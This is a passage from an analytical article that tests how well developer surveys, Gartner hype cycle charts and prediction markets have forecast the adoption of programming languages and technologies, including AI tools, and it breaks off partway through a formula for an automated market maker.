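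Web frameworks, the ready-made foundations on which developers build websites, have followed a similar pattern. Phoenix, a framework for Elixir, replaced Svelte as the most loved in Stack Overflow's 2022 survey and was the most admired in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It scored 79% in 2025, but Stack Overflow still described its use as smaller than that of almost every other framework in the survey. Svelte's admiration score in 2025 was 62.4%, compared with 52.1% for the widely used framework React, but 30.7% of respondents wanted to use React and only 11.1% wanted to use Svelte.

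Dislike hasn't been a good predictor either. In 2022, JetBrains asked developers for their least favourite language and compared the votes with each language's number of users. Perl had the highest ratio at 96%, followed by Visual Basic at 77%, Delphi at 60% and C at 51%. Non-users could apparently vote too, which would inflate these percentages. All four languages were still on Stack Overflow's list three years later, and about a third of Perl's users wanted to keep using it. But three years is a short test for languages that old systems depend on, and some of them may be slowly losing users.

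### Rust's scores over time

Rust is the best evidence for trusting the "most loved" list, because its use has grown since it first topped it. Its score was almost 80% in 2018 and 83.5% in the next edition, which ITPro's *Python is now more popular than Java among developers* covered. It was about 87% in 2022, 84.7% in 2023 and 72.4% in 2025.

JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2024* (2024) described five years of steady growth in the use of Rust and called it the only one of the most popular languages to set a new record for use that year. By 2026, Rust was the 12th most used language in Stack Overflow's survey. But its admiration score stayed near 80% between 2018 and 2023, so the score could not be used to predict when use would grow or by how much. The score then fell by 12 points while use continued to rise.

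Of the 25 languages with usable scores for both 2023 and 2025, 22 fell, including Rust, and the average change was a drop of 6.5 points. These exclude Delphi, whose 2023 figure in SIDN's copy is identical to Julia's and looks like a mistake. A different set of respondents or a change in the survey form could explain such a broad drop. TypeScript fell the most, by 13.7 points, and Rust had the third-largest fall. JetBrains has identified these two languages as the fastest growing, so their scores may have fallen because employers adopted them and brought in reluctant users. But Scala fell by 12.9 points without such growth, so this is only weak evidence.

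Rust's success also has to be weighed against the other languages that users liked as much. A forecaster who bet on every language near the top of the 2022 list would have been right only about Rust and TypeScript, and TypeScript was already widely used, by 34% of developers that year according to JetBrains.

### The languages developers planned to adopt in 2021

JetBrains' 2021 report allows a fairer test because it lists separately the five languages developers most planned to adopt, the five that had grown fastest over the previous five years, and the five that developers were learning. The first list gives developers' stated intentions. The second can be used as a forecast from past use, if one assumes that growing languages will keep growing.

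The outcome data come from JetBrains' 2025 report, which describes TypeScript as having the most dramatic rise of any language over five years. It describes Rust, Go and Kotlin as gaining steadily, though less, and JavaScript and SQL as having reached a plateau. JetBrains publishes most of these trends as charts without printed figures, so the test can use only the direction of change and a rough order.

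| List from 2021 | Languages, in the order given | Rising by 2025 | Not among the risers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to adopt | Go, Kotlin, TypeScript, Python, Rust | Go, Kotlin, TypeScript, Rust | Python |
| Fastest growing so far | Python, TypeScript, Kotlin, SQL, Go | TypeScript, Kotlin, Go | Python, SQL |
| Being learned | JavaScript, Python, TypeScript, Java, Go | TypeScript, Go | JavaScript, Python, Java |

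Intentions did best, with four out of five. It is unclear whether Python counts as a riser. According to JetBrains (2021), 52% of developers used it that year, and 55% did in 2022, but some of that gain may come from the unusual 2021 sample. JetBrains left Python out of the 2025 list of risers and later reported that the growth it had expected hadn't come. Counting Python as a riser would add one to every row and leave the order of the three lists the same.

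The planned-adoption list did better than the trend list because of one language, Rust. Both lists include Go, Kotlin, TypeScript and Python, but the planned-adoption list has Rust where the trend list has SQL. Rust was too small in 2021 to be among the fastest growers, but its use later rose. This is the best evidence in these surveys that asking developers what they plan to use adds something to counting what they already use, but it is only one language in one test. The 2025 report's five-year window also starts a year before the 2021 survey, so part of the growth it measures had already happened when developers were surveyed.

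The order within each list was much less useful. TypeScript rose most but came third among the planned languages, while Go came first and rose slowly. Ranking growth with TypeScript first, Rust, Go and Kotlin tied for second, and Python last gives a rank correlation between plans and growth of about 0.2. The correlation for the trend list is about −0.2, with Rust placed last because it was missing. With five languages, neither correlation differs meaningfully from zero. A forecast of no change would have missed all four rises.

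The share of developers who plan to adopt a language is hard to interpret, as Go's case shows. Go was the language developers most often planned to adopt in JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2020* (2020), and again in 2021, 2022 and 2025. If 11% of developers had adopted it each year and kept using it, its share would have grown by 44 points in four years. In 2024, JetBrains reported that Go's share was stable, even though Go and Rust were the languages developers most often planned to adopt.

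JetBrains reached the same conclusion from its own data in *When Escape Routes Become Toll Roads* (August 2026), which calls asking developers whether they plan to switch a poor predictor of migration. Far fewer developers switch than plan to, even for the most common moves. The paper gives the example of a team with an ageing Java 8 system, which may have every reason to migrate and still not do so.

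Adoption plans made TypeScript easy to underrate, because people who already use a language can't plan to adopt it, and by 2022 a third of developers used TypeScript. Many of the rest came to it through their existing work in JavaScript, which 92% of TypeScript developers also use. In JetBrains' 2025 data, project requirements were the most common reason for switching languages, and developers may not know those requirements months ahead. Kotlin, which JetBrains created, was an exception, because people mostly switched to it by preference.

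### Asking what people used a year ago

Developers' stated plans were a poor guide to later use, so JetBrains now also asks which languages were their main ones 12 months earlier. This lets it count people who actually moved. The answers give two rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose 125 people had a language as their main one last year, 100 have it now, and 75 are in both groups. The retention rate, the share of last year's users who stayed, is 75 out of 125, or 60%. The continuity rate, the share of current users who were already there, is 75 out of 100, or 75%. JetBrains' own worked example swaps these two results.

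About half of the people who had used C as their main language had switched to another, yet C's share as a main language was 2.1%, against 2.0% the year before. This can happen if as many people take up C as leave it. The departure figure may also be mostly noise, since JetBrains had fewer than 100 responses about leaving C and relied on people's memory of the previous year. JetBrains thinks the departure rate might predict a future decline, and the next edition will allow a first check. If C's share is still about 2%, the high departure rate will look like a feature of a language that students pass through, though JetBrains considered that explanation and found that experience made only a small difference.

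This method misses people who stopped programming, since they no longer answer developer surveys. If most users of an old language are near retirement, they will look more loyal to it than they are.

### The Language Promise Index

JetBrains introduced the Language Promise Index in 2024 to turn its survey answers into a forecast. The index combines the growth of a language's audience over five years, the stability of that growth, the share of people who intend to adopt the language, and, counted against it, the share of its users who want to adopt another. JetBrains reports the result in arbitrary units, so a score doesn't translate into a predicted share of developers or a probability of growth.

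Two of the index's four parts describe past use and two describe intentions, so when it gets a language right, outsiders can't tell which half was responsible. The 2024 leaders were TypeScript, Rust and Python, which had all been growing for years, so extrapolating from past growth might have picked them too. The index also relies on the adoption question, which JetBrains itself considers a poor predictor. Even if that question fails to predict what individuals do, it could still help rank languages, provided that about the same fraction of planners follow through for each one. Go's record suggests that the fraction varies between languages.

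JetBrains has looked back at its forecasts twice. In 2024, it checked its 2023 forecasts, which outlined growth prospects for TypeScript and Rust and predicted that JavaScript's share would keep falling, and called them accurate. But the percentage of developers using JavaScript hadn't changed from the year before, so the JavaScript forecast would have failed by that measure. JetBrains counted it as a success because the share who considered JavaScript their *primary* language had fallen by two percentage points. Since JetBrains chose the measure after seeing the result, this success deserves little weight.

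JetBrains was more candid in its second look-back, in August 2026. TypeScript and Rust had risen fastest, as it had expected. It had also predicted some growth for Python, Go and Lua (a small language common in games), but only Go grew. Lua had been near the top of the index and then seemed to hit a ceiling. Three of the five growth forecasts were correct.

If JetBrains had stated each of the five forecasts as a certainty, its Brier score would be 0.4, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. This is a harsh way to score it, since JetBrains claimed no such certainty and "some growth" is a modest forecast. But without stated probabilities, the only alternative is to let the forecaster decide what counts. In the same edition, JetBrains accepted Go's gain in share but discounted Java's and Kotlin's as a sampling effect. It may well have been right, but nobody had set a rule beforehand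 for which gains to discount.

JetBrains publishes its anonymised survey answers, so anyone could run a better test by checking, year by year, whether the share of people planning to adopt a language improves a forecast based only on its past use.

### Forecasting from past use alone

The simplest alternative to asking developers what they like or plan to use is to forecast from earlier counts of use. Stack Overflow's figures for the four most used languages allow a small test of this method for 2026. DJS Research's *JavaScript continues to be the most commonly used programming language* provides the 2023 figures, and Stack Overflow provides those for 2025. For each language, the trend forecast adds half of the change between 2023 and 2025 to the 2025 figure.

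| Language | Used, 2023 | Used, 2025 (persistence) | Trend forecast for 2026 | Used, 2026 | Desired, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 63.6% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 62% | 33.5% |
| HTML/CSS | 53.0% | 61.9% | 66.4% | 58% | 33.8% |
| SQL | 48.7% | 58.6% | 63.6% | 58% | 35.6% |
| Python | 49.3% | 57.9% | 62.2% | 58% | 39.3% |

Assuming no change missed by an average of about 2 points, while extending the trend missed by about 6. Assuming no change was closer for all four languages. Python is the clearest example. Stack Overflow described its 7-point rise between 2024 and 2025 as an acceleration, but a year later its share was the same. The "desired" percentages, taken literally as forecasts, missed by an average of 23 points.

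Because the "desired" figures record wishes, it is fairer to check whether they rank later changes in use correctly than to take them literally. Between 2025 and 2026 they roughly did. Python and SQL had the highest "desired" figures and held steady, while HTML/CSS and JavaScript each lost about 4 points.

The pattern was reversed in the two years before that, from 2023 to 2025. Adding Bash, the language of command-line scripts, gives five languages with figures for both years. Bash gained 16 points, SQL 10, HTML/CSS and Python about 9 each, and JavaScript 2. The "desired" order in 2023 was JavaScript, Python, HTML/CSS, SQL and Bash, the exact reverse of the order by growth, for a rank correlation of −1. The "admired" percentages had a correlation of 0.1 with growth. Part of the reason is that languages already in wide use tend to rank higher on "desired" and have less room to grow. The order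 by use in 2023 had a correlation of 0.9 with the order by use in 2025.

These tests are small and cover only the top languages of 2025, so they omit any that had fallen out of the top group by then. Bash's 16-point gain in two years also seems too large to be real, and the number of respondents nearly halved over the same period. If the remaining respondents tend to select more languages, every language will seem to grow, and a trend forecast will project that false growth forward. That may be why persistence outperformed the trend forecast so easily in 2026.

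TypeScript's history in the JetBrains surveys doesn't depend on that sample, and the result is similar. Its share rose from 12% in 2017 to 34% in 2022, or 4.4 points a year. Continuing that trend gives 43% for 2024, while persistence, which assumes no change, gives 34%. The actual figure was 35%, so the trend missed by 8 points and persistence by 1. JavaScript fell from 69% in 2021 to 65% in 2022 and 61% in 2024. Both methods missed its 2024 share by 4 points, with the trend too low and persistence too high.

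The direction of past trends in language use has been a more reliable guide than their speed. JetBrains reported in 2021 that Ruby, Objective-C and Scala had declined over five years. In 2025 it still listed Ruby and Objective-C as declining, along with PHP, which it had added in 2022. A company considering a ten-year project in Ruby would have learned more from the list of declining languages than from any survey question about who enjoys using Ruby.

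### AI tools, where people can switch quickly

Use of AI tools changes much faster than use of languages, and the persistence forecast, which assumes no change, has done badly for them. In 2025, 30.9% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI agents at work and another 17.4% planned to. If everyone who planned to use them did, the share would reach 48%. In the 2026 survey, 66% of AI users worked with coding agents. If about 78.5% of respondents still used AI, as in 2025, then about 52% of all respondents used coding agents. On that estimate, the forecast from stated plans was roughly 4 points too low and the persistence forecast 21 points too low.

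The questions weren't identical, and the total could be accurate even if individual answers weren't, since some people who planned to use agents may not have, while others who had ruled them out may have started. Still, this is the opposite of the result for Go. An agent takes minutes to install and doesn't require anyone to rewrite a system, so a developer who wants one can often just start using it. Plans probably predict later use better when respondents can make the decision themselves.

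The competition between AI models changed even faster. In 2025, 81.4% of those who answered the question had used OpenAI's GPT models and 42.8% had used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. By 2026, Stack Overflow found the two companies about level. A forecast that usage would stay the same would have missed this, as would the "desired" figures, in which GPT led Claude Sonnet by 51.2% to 33.3%. The "admired" figures did point to the change, with Claude Sonnet at 67.5% and GPT at 61.2%. But one of Google's Gemini models was also ahead of GPT on that measure, at 65.2%, and Google came a distant third. Companies replace their models every few months, so a score for last year's model may be a poor predictor of which one people will choose next year.

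JetBrains has also asked a question that comes closer to asking what developers expect. In mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it asked developers to name technologies they found promising, in their own words. The most common answer was AI and machine learning, and the programming language named most often was Rust. By 2025, 85% of its respondents regularly used AI tools, and Rust was one of the two fastest-rising languages. Respondents in 2022 also named blockchain, but in 2024 only 3% of developers were building anything for it. The answers can't be scored properly, because the question set no deadline or threshold for "promising" and people may have used the word to mean that they liked a technology. Still, AI and Rust held up better than the top of the "most loved" list or of the list of languages people planned to adopt.

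## Hype cycle placements and trend lists checked years later

JetBrains' question about promising technologies set no deadline, which made the answers hard to score. Gartner's hype cycle charts, published since 1995, do include deadlines. Analysts mark each technology with how many years they expect it to take to reach mainstream use. Anyone can compare an old chart with what happened next, but doing so is harder than it sounds.

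Each position on the hype cycle chart is a judgement that Gartner's analysts negotiate among themselves, without polling users. But companies consult the chart for much the same reason as they consult popularity polls, to guess which new technologies will last.

### What the curve shows

Gartner's hype cycle chart is a curve with technologies marked as dots. A technology starts at a "trigger", such as a public demonstration, and rises to a "peak of inflated expectations" as the press takes it up. When early products disappoint, it slides into a "trough of disillusionment". It then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" as companies learn what it is good for, and ends on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's own account of the method, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), puts the start of the plateau at about 30% adoption among a technology's target audience. At the foot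 of the slope, adoption is often well below 5%.

The line combines a bell curve, for excitement that rises and fades, with an S curve, for a technology that improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The table adds these curves for two hypothetical technologies. Both cause the same initial excitement, but only one becomes useful. The units are arbitrary.

| Year | Attention from novelty | Attention from usefulness, if it succeeds | Total | Attention from usefulness, if it fails | Total |
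|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 70 | 4 | 74 | 4 | 74 |
| 3 | 35 | 8 | 43 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 | 28 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 45 | 47 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 5 | 5 |

In year 3 the totals are 43 and 40, and an analyst could reasonably place both technologies just past the peak of the hype cycle. Both placements would be accurate, but the recovery the curve predicts would happen for only one of them, because the other technology fails.

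Jackie Fenn, the Gartner analyst who drew the first chart, took the style of its stage names from *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's story of a traveller who reaches his destination. The blogger Gerard traces the idea behind the chart to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation is useful to an IT department. Fosdick was less optimistic than Bunyan's story, because he wanted to help readers tell which technologies would flourish and which would fail, and did not assume that all of them would recover.

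The clearest forecast on a hype cycle chart is not a dot's position, which describes the technology's current stage, but its label, which shows how many years analysts expect the technology to take to reach the plateau. Analysts choose among ranges such as two to five years, five to ten years, or more than ten. The 2018 version of the method, which Gerard quotes, also has a label for technologies expected to become obsolete before they reach the plateau.

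The height of the line on a hype cycle chart has no clear meaning. In their 2003 paper, Linden and Fenn called the vertical axis "visibility", while current charts call it "expectations". They gave each technology its own scale, so two dots at the same height may be getting different amounts of attention. They also said that analysts place a technology mostly by its hype in the early stages and mostly by its maturity later on. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) found that the axis has no operational definition, so outsiders have no rule for measuring a technology's height that would give them Gartner's answer.

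### How analysts place the dots

In interviews with academic researchers, Gartner analysts said that each dot on a hype cycle chart is assigned to an analyst, who defends its position in long rounds of calls and meetings. The people named on the chart may be responsible for only a few of its dots. One interviewee typically handled four or five on a chart of 25, and said that 50 or 60 people might argue over a chart, and as many as 400 over the largest.

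The owners draw on market forecasts, vendor briefings, conversations with clients and sometimes Google Trends data on how often people search for a term. One of them called the final position a "judgment call". Another admitted that people tend to think the technology they study is more advanced than it is and to move its dot too quickly. He said newer analysts feel they have to move every dot every year.

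Arguing with colleagues should catch some of this, but the published dot doesn't show how much they disagreed. If 30 analysts would put a technology at the peak and 30 in the trough, readers see one dot somewhere between the two, just as they would if all 60 had agreed on that position.

Publishing the charts can also change what they describe, much as publishing a poll can. One analyst said vendors sometimes adjust their plans to fit the charts, and another had worked with large American banks that used them to help decide how to spend their innovation budgets. Some clients later complained that they had bought a technology early because of a chart and that it had then languished.

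One analyst said that dots on the Hype Cycle never move backwards, because that would amount to admitting a mistake. But THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, moved from the slope in 2023 back to the trough in 2024. Gartner attributed the move to a wave of new services with problems such as unreliability and fluctuating costs. If analysts usually avoid such corrections, though, most mistakes will show up as dots that stand still or vanish, so steady movement to the right is weak evidence that a technology has matured.

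### Following technologies from one chart to the next

Dedehayir and Steinert used Gartner's own records to follow 46 energy and utility technologies from 2003 to 2009. On average, a technology advanced by 0.23 of a stage a year. At that pace it would need about 21.8 years to pass through all five stages, whereas Linden and Fenn had described five to eight years as normal. They expected even the slow technologies they called "long-fuse" to take only one or two decades. Four of the 46 entered the records only at the last stage, so a reader would have had no early notice of them. Most of the others dropped out before completing the cycle.

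The 21.8-year figure extrapolates from a short period in which the average technology moved about 1.4 stages. It also describes energy, where companies keep equipment for decades, and software would probably move faster. But Mark Raskino, who wrote a book about the chart with Fenn, has also given a much longer range than five to eight years. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, he said a cycle takes 10 to 30 years and acknowledged that some technologies never leave the trough.

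Dedehayir and Steinert also reviewed 23 results from earlier research on hype cycles. The original researchers had claimed nine as hype cycles, but Dedehayir and Steinert accepted four. Without an agreed measure of height, researchers have a lot of freedom in deciding whether a bumpy line has a peak, a trough and a recovery.

The best-known check is *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who wrote it after finding no useful retrospective of the charts. It covers all 17 of Gartner's charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. They contained more than 200 technologies, more than 50 of which appeared only once. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "Not that well". Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of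 innovation*). He thought people believe in the pattern because of survivorship bias and because they misremember past predictions as better than they were.

*The Economist*'s August 2024 article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies it traced went from excitement through disappointment to wide adoption. About six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover.

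These two estimates are consistent if every technology that rises again goes on to wide use. Out of 100 technologies, 50 would fall into the trough and 20 of those would recover. The other 50 would either spread without a slump, as cloud computing and social media did according to *The Economist*, or fade before reaching the trough. Predicting that every technology in the trough will recover would give a Brier score of 0.6. Giving each one a 40% chance would score 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The chart's shape is thus a bad forecast if taken literally, and even the corrected base rate helps very little in predicting what happens to any one technology.

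The six-in-ten figure may also change, because a technology that hasn't recovered yet could still do so. AI had a burst of excitement in the 1960s and slumps in the 1970s and 1990s, and would have been counted as a failure in 1995. *The Economist* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who doubts that such "vibe-based data" can support definite conclusions.

### What a missing dot can mean

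The difficulty in all three tests is deciding what happened to a technology that disappears from the chart. Linden and Fenn listed several possibilities in 2003, with examples.

| Why a technology drops out | Their example | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Makers build it into other products | Push technology, which sends content to users unasked | Yes, without its own name |
| It merges with something else | Machine learning and regression, which became data mining | Yes, under another name |
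| It works, but too few people want it | Video on demand | Not at the time |
| A rival replaces it | Analogue high-definition television | No |

Linden and Fenn called video on demand a "ghost" technology, one on hold because it had failed to deliver on its promises. Many households now watch television this way. Linden and Fenn allowed that ghosts could re-emerge, usually inside other technologies, so their paper was not exactly wrong. But a researcher who coded ghosts as failures would have had to reverse the entry for video on demand within about ten years.

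Some technologies disappear from Gartner's chart of emerging technologies for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Gartner assessed 1,800 technologies in 2010, and a technology that leaves this chart may belong on a more specialised one. An analyst told interviewers that technologies now stay for at most three years, to make room for new ones. If a normal technology needs five to eight years to complete the cycle, the chart can never follow one from beginning to end. When Gartner dropped "big data" from the chart, people in that industry were dismayed and commentators wondered whether it had stalled.

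The measured success rate can depend heavily on how a researcher counts technologies that appear once and vanish. Suppose 200 technologies appear on a set of charts, and 60 clearly succeed while 50 appear once and vanish. Counting the 50 as failures gives a success rate of 30%, leaving them out gives 40%, and counting them as successes gives 55%. No single rule is right for all 50, so the only reliable approach is to look up what became of each one. That takes a lot of work, which may be why nobody published a count as basic as Mullany's until 2016.

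Checking every technology on the old charts still misses those that analysts left out. Gerard notes that the smartphone first appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, without ever having been at the peak. A Gartner analyst said the firm now tells new analysts to "remember the smartphone" when they feel like dismissing something. To count such omissions, a researcher has to start with a list of technologies in wide use today and look for each one on the old charts.

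### Advice about timing, or a forecast

Gartner tells its critics that the chart helps companies time their investments and was never meant to predict the future. Fenn has called it "a mirror held up to reality". Linden and Fenn advised companies against buying a technology because it was fashionable or ignoring one because it had gone out of fashion. They recommended choosing between technologies with other methods that rate the options against each other. Analysts also tell aggressive adopters to look at technologies near the peak and conservative ones to wait.

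This is a fair defence against some of the criticism. A manager can use the chart to resist a vendor's sales pitch even if half the technologies on it fail. And a company that waits until a technology is on the slope avoids most of the failures, because analysts put a technology there after seeing that companies can use it. Used this way, the chart is much like a count of current use, which is a decent guide to what lasts.

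But advice about when to invest depends on how likely the technology is to recover. Suppose a company can run a trial in the trough for $1 million and will get back $2 million if the technology recovers and nothing if it doesn't. If recovery is certain, the company gains $1 million. If the chance is 40%, it loses $200,000 on average. With a $3 million payoff, the trial is worth running in both cases, though at 40% the average gain is only $200,000. A company can't make this decision from a technology's position on the curve, and a reader who trusts the recovery drawn there will invest too often.

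Gartner also presents the chart as predictive. It tells clients on its website that the method gives a view of how a technology "will evolve over time". Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies conform to the pattern because people are the constant in it. A label such as "mainstream in two to five years" is also a forecast of when adoption will happen, whether or not clients use it for timing.

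### Scoring the years labels

In a press release, Gartner (2010) listed nine technologies that it expected to be transformational. It expected three to become mainstream in less than five years and the other six to take longer. All nine predictions can now be checked against which technologies were mainstream by 2015.

| Gartner's horizon in 2010 | Technologies | Mainstream by 2015? |
|---|---|---|
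| Under five years | Media tablets, cloud computing, cloud and web platforms | Yes, all three |
| Over five years | 3D printing, context delivery architectures, mobile robots, autonomous vehicles, terahertz waves, human augmentation | No, none |

All nine forecasts were correct. A forecaster who said that nothing on the list would arrive by 2015 would have got six right, so the labels added some information, though less than the score suggests. Apple had begun selling the iPad in April 2010, six months before the press release, and companies were already moving to cloud services, so a forecaster who projected those sales forward could have done as well. The forecasts for cloud computing and cloud platforms are also nearly the same forecast counted twice. Gartner chose to publicise these nine technologies out of the 1,800 it assessed that year.

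In the same release, Gartner reported that cloud computing had passed its peak of hype and would soon disappoint business users. *The Economist* later described its rise as nearly a straight line, with neither a euphoric phase nor a bust. On that view, Gartner was right about the date but wrong about the slump.

"Over five years" is also an easy forecast to get right, because it has no end date. Mullany noted that quantum computing was already more than a decade away on the 2000 chart and probably still was in 2016. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) quotes the passage, which puts brain–computer interfaces, sometimes called human augmentation, in the same group. The 2000 label for quantum computing was correct, since ten years passed without mainstream use, but it would also have been correct for a technology that never reaches mainstream use.

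Analysts can revise the shorter labels every year, which makes them hard to test. In 2011, Gartner expected consumerization, the use of consumer devices and services at work, to reach the plateau in five to ten years. A year later it expected two to five, according to APMdigest's *Gartner Releases 2012 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (2012). The first label covers 2016 to 2021 and the second covers 2014 to 2017, an overlap of about a year. If a researcher can choose the more accurate label afterward, nearly any arrival date between 2014 and 2021 counts as a success. A fair test uses the first label and treats later ones as separate forecasts made with less time to go.

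The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, publishes technology predictions each year and later scores them itself. This is better than not checking them, but it has the same weakness as JetBrains choosing its measure for JavaScript after seeing the result. The software consultancy Thoughtworks sorts tools in its Technology Radar by whether it would advise using them. This advice has no date, so no outcome can strictly prove it wrong. It could still be tested by grouping all the tools in an old edition by how common they were at the time, then checking whether the higher-rated tools in each group were more widely used five years later.

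### Generative AI's placement in 2024

According to Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, generative AI was on a Gartner chart as early as 2020. It was at the top of the AI chart in 2023. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) declared it over the peak, with business attention shifting to uses that would pay for themselves. BigDATAwire (2024) described it as still in the peak region but about to enter the trough. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting ‘Trough of Disillusionment’* (2024) quotes a June report in which Gartner had already judged that investments in generative AI had mostly yet to deliver the business value people expected.

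The placement matched the mood that summer. Shares in leading Western AI companies had fallen 10% from their peak the month before, according to *The Economist*, and the US Census Bureau found that 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. But if the placement meant that adoption or spending was about to slump, it was badly wrong.

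By December 2026, a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The 2024 figure covered only AI used in producing goods and services, so the two may not be fully comparable, but a change of wording is unlikely to account for a fivefold rise. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. The AI company Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026).

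By Linden and Fenn's thresholds, a technology climbs most of the slope as adoption rises from about 5% to 25%. Adoption among American businesses made that rise in a little over two years. The 2024 placement is therefore defensible as a measure of adoption at the time, but a buyer who relied on it to wait for prices or products to settle would have missed most of the growth.

There was disappointment too, mostly about returns. McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. Developers' opinions of AI tools also became less favourable between 2023 and 2025, even as they used the tools more. These figures fit what Gartner wrote about business value better than they fit the falling line. Gartner can be called right if the trough means unhappiness with results, but wrong if it means a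 loss of interest. The chart doesn't settle which meaning applies, because its axis has no operational definition.

Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026), in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, used public data to look for a boom and bust in generative AI. They examined venture capital investment, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage, reasoning that all of these should fall if people were losing faith in the technology. According to Esade's summary of the work, *Has the AI hype peaked?*, they found strong growth and no boom and bust, apart from fluctuations in news coverage. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which they suspected was because universities were on holiday. They describe their study as exploratory rather than a confirmation of any theory.

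Investment is probably the best of these measures, because investors put money behind what they expect. Searches are harder to interpret, because people who type "ChatGPT" into Google may be curious about it, or may use it every day and be looking for the login page. A rise in searches can therefore reflect either hype or adoption, which rises on the hype cycle's slope of enlightenment anyway. Searches can also fall while use grows if people switch to an app.

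News counts have a different fault. An article about a failed project adds as much to the total as one about a breakthrough. Linden and Fenn's diagram marks positive hype on the way up and negative hype on the way down, but a plain count combines them, so a technology receiving mostly bad press could look as if it were still at its peak. Sorting the articles by tone would help, though the researcher would then have to decide which ones are negative.

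Gartner placed generative AI differently for different uses. In July 2024, Gartner put generative AI for procurement, the buying of a company's supplies, at the peak and expected it to reach the plateau within two years (Gartner, 2024). Its evidence included a survey in which 73% of procurement leaders expected to adopt the technology by the end of that year. The two years ended in July 2026, and the forecast is specific enough to score. Scoring it would take a survey of procurement departments, because figures for businesses in general don't show what one department does. Adoption of about 30% would count as a pass.

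### Claims from October 2026 to check later

Gartner (2026) published its latest AI chart with three figures that people can check in the next two years. It found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also predicted that by the end of 2027, organisations would cancel more than 40% of projects to build or use agents because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control.

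The 60% figure is what organisations expect to do themselves, so it is closer to a stated plan than to a forecast by Gartner. Taken as a forecast, it means the share will more than triple by October 2028, whereas a persistence forecast leaves it at 17%. Developers' plans for agents came fairly close to their later use, but an organisation usually needs a budget and approval from its security and legal staff before it can act on its plans. A result near 40% would miss both forecasts by about the same amount. To score them, Gartner will need to survey the same kinds of organisation with the same definition of "deployed", which may or may not include a pilot in one department.

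Gartner's forecast of cancellations could come true even as deployment grows. If 60 of 100 organisations run three projects each and cancel 40% of the total, they will cancel 72 projects and keep 108, so all 60 could still have an agent in use. Outsiders can't easily check the 40% figure because companies seldom announce dropped projects. The result also depends on whether the total includes projects that start in 2027, which will have had little time to fail. To make the forecast checkable, Gartner would need to publish how many projects it is following and when they began.

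## Experiments comparing prediction markets with polls

Gartner's charts don't show how likely a technology is to recover. Prediction markets and prediction polls both produce a probability for a defined event, such as "more than 4% of developers will report using Tern in the 2031 survey", and anyone can score that probability once the result is known.

Researchers have run large experiments comparing the accuracy of prediction markets and prediction polls. The polls in these experiments collect a probability from each participant, score it afterwards and use the scores to decide whose answers count most. Popularity polls do none of this, so a headline such as Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* doesn't apply to surveys in general.

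Election polls are more like popularity polls, since they report what voters intend today, and markets have usually predicted results better than they have. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises a comparison by Berg and colleagues (2008) between the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for trading on elections, and 964 polls from five US presidential races. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and it was clearly more accurate than the polls more than 100 days ahead. The comparison is a little unfair, because a poll taken in June isn't meant as a forecast for November, but people who choose a programming language from a developer survey do use the survey as a forecast.

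### How a market forms a price

A typical prediction market contract pays a fixed amount, say $100, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening expects an average payout of $60, so they expect to profit by buying the contract for less.

The traditional design is the *continuous double auction*, in which traders buy from and sell to one another. Suppose the highest offer to buy the Tern contract is $38 and the lowest offer to sell it is $45. If a trader buys at $45, the market's forecast becomes 45% and stays there until the next trade, whatever happens to Tern in the meantime. The $7 gap between the offers is the bid–ask spread. A wide spread may mean the last price is out of date.

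Under some assumptions about how cautious traders are, a prediction market's price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by how much money each has. If a trader with $9,000 believes an event is 70% likely and another with $1,000 believes it is 20% likely, a contract that pays $100 if the event happens would trade at $65. Good forecasters make money, so their beliefs get more weight in later prices.

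An *automated market maker* is a program that always quotes a price, so traders never have to wait for a partner. The best-known version is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the formula for a yes-or-no question:

price of "yes" = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

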